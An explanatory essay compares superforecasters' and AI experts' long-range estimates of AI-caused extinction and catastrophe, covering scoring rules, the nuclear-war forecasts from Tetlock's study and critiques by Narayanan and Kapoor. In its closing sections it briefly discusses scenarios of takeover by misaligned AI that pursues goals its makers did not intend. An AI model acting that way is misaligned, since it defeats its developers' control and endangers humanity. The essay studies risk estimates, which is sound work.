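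Both groups may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics. Superforecasters gave similar answers, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it on 20 November. Experts certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

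Newer risk estimates suggest that the speed of AI progress affects the risk, but not enough to explain all of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. If superforecasters in 2022 had assumed slow progress throughout, and the same factor of five applied to extinction, changing that assumption to rapid progress would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

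Without any assumption about speed, the LEAP panel's experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% from AI experts in the XPT. This doesn't mean that AI experts have become less worried, because the LEAP panel also includes many economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and experts gave 62%.

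AI systems have become good short-range forecasters, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test. But the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that when four leading models were asked about an AI catastrophe by 2100, their median forecast was 12.3%. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was 2.13%. The models had four more years of news to draw on, but the difference is another reason to doubt that skill on short-range questions leads forecasters to the same view of the long-range risk.

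### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, about eight years after participants answered them. That is beyond the supposed five-year limit, so the results will test that limit. Researchers will also be able to check whether people who did well over three years still do well over eight, and whether those people hold different views about extinction.

The questions cover global temperatures, the cost of green hydrogen, deaths in public health emergencies, and the share of the US economy made up by software and information services. Another asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters'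 by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

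## If accuracy falls with distance, whose estimate should lose weight?

Both groups' estimates should lose weight, because both cover the same 78 years. Whether giving them less weight should raise or lower someone's own estimate depends on what they would have believed without the forecasts.

Short-range contests can favour people who ignore rare disasters, which would be a reason to give less weight to superforecasters in particular. But the contest that first identified superforecasters had few questions about rare disasters, so this probably doesn't explain much of their low estimate.

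### A discount for both sides

People also use the weakness of long-range forecasting against high estimates of AI risk. In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Tarar argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and that worrying about extinction distracts from harms we can already observe. Tarar mainly criticizes experts who think AI could destroy humanity.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject both groups' numbers as a basis for policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, calculating from a trusted theory, and pointing to the forecaster's good record. Asteroid forecasters can use the first two, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters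 have no comparable events and no such theory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record is enough either, because being very good at predicting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year more credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting as research. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify, so they mainly discuss why the estimates might be too high. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would make things worse. This is a good reply to their views on policy, but it does not make either group's estimate more reliable.

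Nobody has shown that knowing about AI helps people forecast 78 years ahead. In the 25-year study, expertise helped with nuclear proliferation but not with borders. This weakens the argument for discounting only the superforecasters, which is that their authority comes from their record and the experts' comes from knowing about AI, so superforecasters lose more if the record stops counting at long range. The experts may also have their own problem at long range, since Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only when the outcome was far away.

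### What to fall back on

Giving a forecast less weight means giving more weight to something else. Even when a forecast is no better than chance, 50% is the wrong replacement. For example, a forecaster who cannot tell which of 100 countries will have a coup next year should not give each of them a 50% chance.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much the fallback estimate matters when it and a group's forecast each get half the weight. It combines the two by averaging the logarithms of their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which is a common way to combine small probabilities.

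| Fallback estimate | Superforecasters' 0.38% becomes | AI experts' 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.18% |

With a fallback of 50%, the same method would turn a one-in-a-million risk into one in a thousand, only because the forecast was uncertain. Giving the superforecasters less weight lowers the estimate if the fallback is 0.01%. Their critics therefore need a reason to choose a fallback above the superforecasters' own 0.38%.

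They could start from the experts' estimate. Averaging the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% in the same way gives about 1.1% with equal weights, and 1.8% with three-quarters of the weight on the experts. This is again an illustration, and it assumes that the experts' estimate deserves some weight at this distance.

Another option is to use a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects some reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, but acknowledges that such AI would be unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor consider several, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argue that none helps us estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Choosing a reference class takes judgement about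 the same distant future, so it doesn't avoid the problem that accuracy may fall with distance.

### Can ignoring rare disasters improve a forecaster's record?

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 years will pass without the disaster, and if they do, the forecaster who said 0.1% will have the better score. Anyone choosing between the forecasters by their records would then probably choose the wrong one.

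The forecaster who said 2% would still do better on average. In a year without the disaster, saying 0.1% instead of 2% improves a Brier score by only 0.0004. If the disaster happens, it worsens the score by 0.038, which takes 94 disaster-free years to offset. But forecasting records are too short for this to average out.

Some critics conclude that better short-range forecasters could even have worse judgement about catastrophes. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, also describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

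But ignoring rare disasters probably had little influence on who became a superforecaster. The GJP's organisers mostly avoided questions with very low probabilities, and on any they did ask, ignoring a 2% risk would have improved a forecaster's score very little. Forecasters had far more to gain from doing well on ordinary questions. Moving from 60% to 70% on an event that then happens improves a Brier score by 0.07, about 175 times as much as saying 0.1% instead of 2% for a disaster that doesn't happen.

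The XPT did not reward low extinction forecasts either, because under reciprocal scoring nobody could gain by betting that humanity would survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposite from the weakness of scoring. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows them too but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

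The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone answers, so the main point holds. It is as much a problem for people who defend the low estimates as for those who defend the high ones.

### What happened with forecasts of nuclear war

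In the 1997 part of the 25-year study, Tetlock and colleagues asked 11 proliferation experts and 23 other participants how likely a rare disaster was: the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The table shows their average answers.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the experts scored better. This doesn't show that they understood the risk better, since the lower forecast always scores better when the event doesn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance that nobody used one in those 25 years.

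Some other evidence suggests that the experts' judgement was better. They had also done better on proliferation, and their answers for different time horizons were more consistent. If the risk is the same every year, a 5% chance over 10 years implies 40% over 100, which matches the experts' average. The non-experts' 13% over 10 years implies 75% over 100, but they said 42%. This is a rough check, because it uses averages of many people's answers and the risk may change over time.

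The researchers had hoped that knowing who was more accurate would help them choose between long-range forecasts, but the two groups nearly agreed in their 50- and 100-year forecasts. Participants' general views mattered more as the horizon grew. The correlation between seeing nuclear deterrence as fragile and expecting nuclear war rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100 years. General views may also matter more in AI forecasts at longer horizons, where people have less evidence.

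Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the groups would have scored if war had broken out. They used the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and lower is better for both. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't, where *f* is the forecast probability.

| What happened | Brier, experts | Brier, non-experts | Log, experts | Log, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
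| No nuclear war (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

If there had been a war, the non-experts would have been more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues say that, as a matter of logic, top forecasters will look foolish after any disaster they dismissed more firmly than the public did. They also ask whether top forecasters have adapted to ordinary events and so are more likely to miss extreme ones.

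### The case for logarithmic scoring

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores for forecasts of catastrophes. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, so it barely distinguishes between forecasters who gave a disaster very different small probabilities. If the disaster happens, someone who gave it a 3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.94, and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 3.5 and 13.8. Anyone who said the disaster was impossible gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

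Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a threat, which Tetlock and colleagues think is what society wants from them. In the example of the 2% disaster, the forecaster who said 0.1% would need 156 years without a disaster to recover under logarithmic scoring, compared with 94 under Brier scoring.

But until the disaster happens, the lower forecast still scores better under the logarithmic rule. After 20 years without one, the forecaster who said 0.1% would be ahead under either rule. Switching to logarithmic scoring affects how forecasters behave if they are thinking about the penalty, but it can't show who is right about an event that hasn't happened.

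Narayanan and Kapoor worry that large penalties push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. For example, someone might be 90% sure that a risk is one in a million but think there is a 10% chance that it's really 5%. Under both scoring rules, this person gets the best expected score by saying 0.5%, the weighted average of the two possibilities, although their best guess is far lower. That is the probability that follows from their beliefs, so it isn't really an exaggeration. But a small doubt about one's own reasoning can account for most of a risk estimate.

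### Why the record may still count

Some skill may remain even if it fades with distance. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving top forecasters no weight means being certain that a sudden break has made the past useless as a guide. Sceptics reply that past success guarantees nothing, and that the greater danger is false reassurance about things nobody can know.

Even a small weight can change the estimate. If someone starts with the experts' 3% and gives the superforecasters a tenth of the total weight, averaging log-odds lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The objection to giving them zero weight therefore has some practical importance, though it doesn't establish what their weight should be.

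Defenders also argue that superforecasters have had a lot of practice at turning vague considerations into probabilities, which most people do badly. It would be strange if that practice made them worse than everyone else at long-range questions. Critics can accept that practice improves judgement and still worry that contests selected people who had always been too relaxed about disasters. But the defenders have the stronger argument, because the GJP had few questions on which such people could gain an advantage.

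Karger declines to choose a group. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, he says superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them in normal times, but if AI is changing the world quickly, people may need the knowledge of those working at the frontier. Superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress since 2022 add some support for relying on frontier knowledge, but they don't settle the matter, because accuracy on the tournament's early questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk.

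Instead, he suggests testing a decision with both the superforecasters' 0.3% and the experts' 3%. If the choice is the same either way, there is no need to decide whom to trust. In a world of 8 billion people, a policy that reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth would save about 3 million lives on average by the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million by the experts'. A cheap policy would be worth it in both cases, while a very costly one might be worth it only by the experts' estimate.

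Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because the stakes are so large that even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures. If they had to use one group's estimate, they would use the superforecasters', on the grounds that trained forecasters have generally done better than domain experts. But that comparison comes from short-range forecasts, so it too may not hold at long range.

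### Doubts that have nothing to do with distance

The two groups in the XPT differed in more than forecasting skill. In the organisers' report, about 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 42% figure covers all 80 experts, only 32 of whom specialised in AI. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, so the experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. But people may also join because they have studied the risks and found them serious, in which case the link wouldn't be a sign of bias.

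Karger says the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join a long tournament, and three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both groups' estimates could therefore differ from those of the wider populations they came from. Participants also saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, which may have raised some answers.

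Forecasters with good records don't all give low estimates. Samotsvety (2022), a group that recruited most of its members for their accuracy and includes a few superforecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The estimate combines 11 forecasts, after removing the highest and lowest, and assumes no other catastrophe first prevents advanced AI from being built.

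Five of the 11 had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and their combined estimate was 14%. So the movement may explain part of the group's concern, but 14% is still far above 0.38%. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a wide range for people chosen mainly for good judgement. It's hard to see how we could use short-range forecasting records to decide which of them to believe.

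Samotsvety's forecasters may have known more about the subject. Most had at least skimmed a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. But the XPT had a much larger sample and offered prizes for careful forecasts.

The groups also expected advanced AI at different times, which accounts for part of their disagreement about extinction risk. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or transform the world to a similar extent, would arrive within 20 years. In a survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave similarly defined AI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when the organisers asked them to assume that such AI would arrive by then.

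XPT participants have given conflicting accounts of how hard people worked. One said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that a teammate ruled out extinction unless God decided on it. A second lost interest after the first round and stopped taking part. Another thought that the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning, while others made the same complaint about the sceptics. Some participants said that the number of questions and the written comment threads made it hard to explore a disagreement in depth.

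These accounts are a reason to doubt that either group's estimate reflects months of careful work by everyone in it. But in the organisers' smaller 2023 project, people had more time to spend on AI alone, and few of them changed their minds. Karger says he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have led them to agree.

The 0.38% estimate covers only extinction. If AI took permanent control but left a million people alive, that would count as survival in this forecast but as a takeover in Samotsvety's. Both estimates could be right if only 1.5% of takeovers led to extinction by 2100, or 2.7% using the lower figure of 14%. Someone who thinks a takeover would usually kill everyone can't accept both. The 0.38% also leaves out most of the ways AI could go disastrously wrong, so it can't stand for the total chance of disaster.
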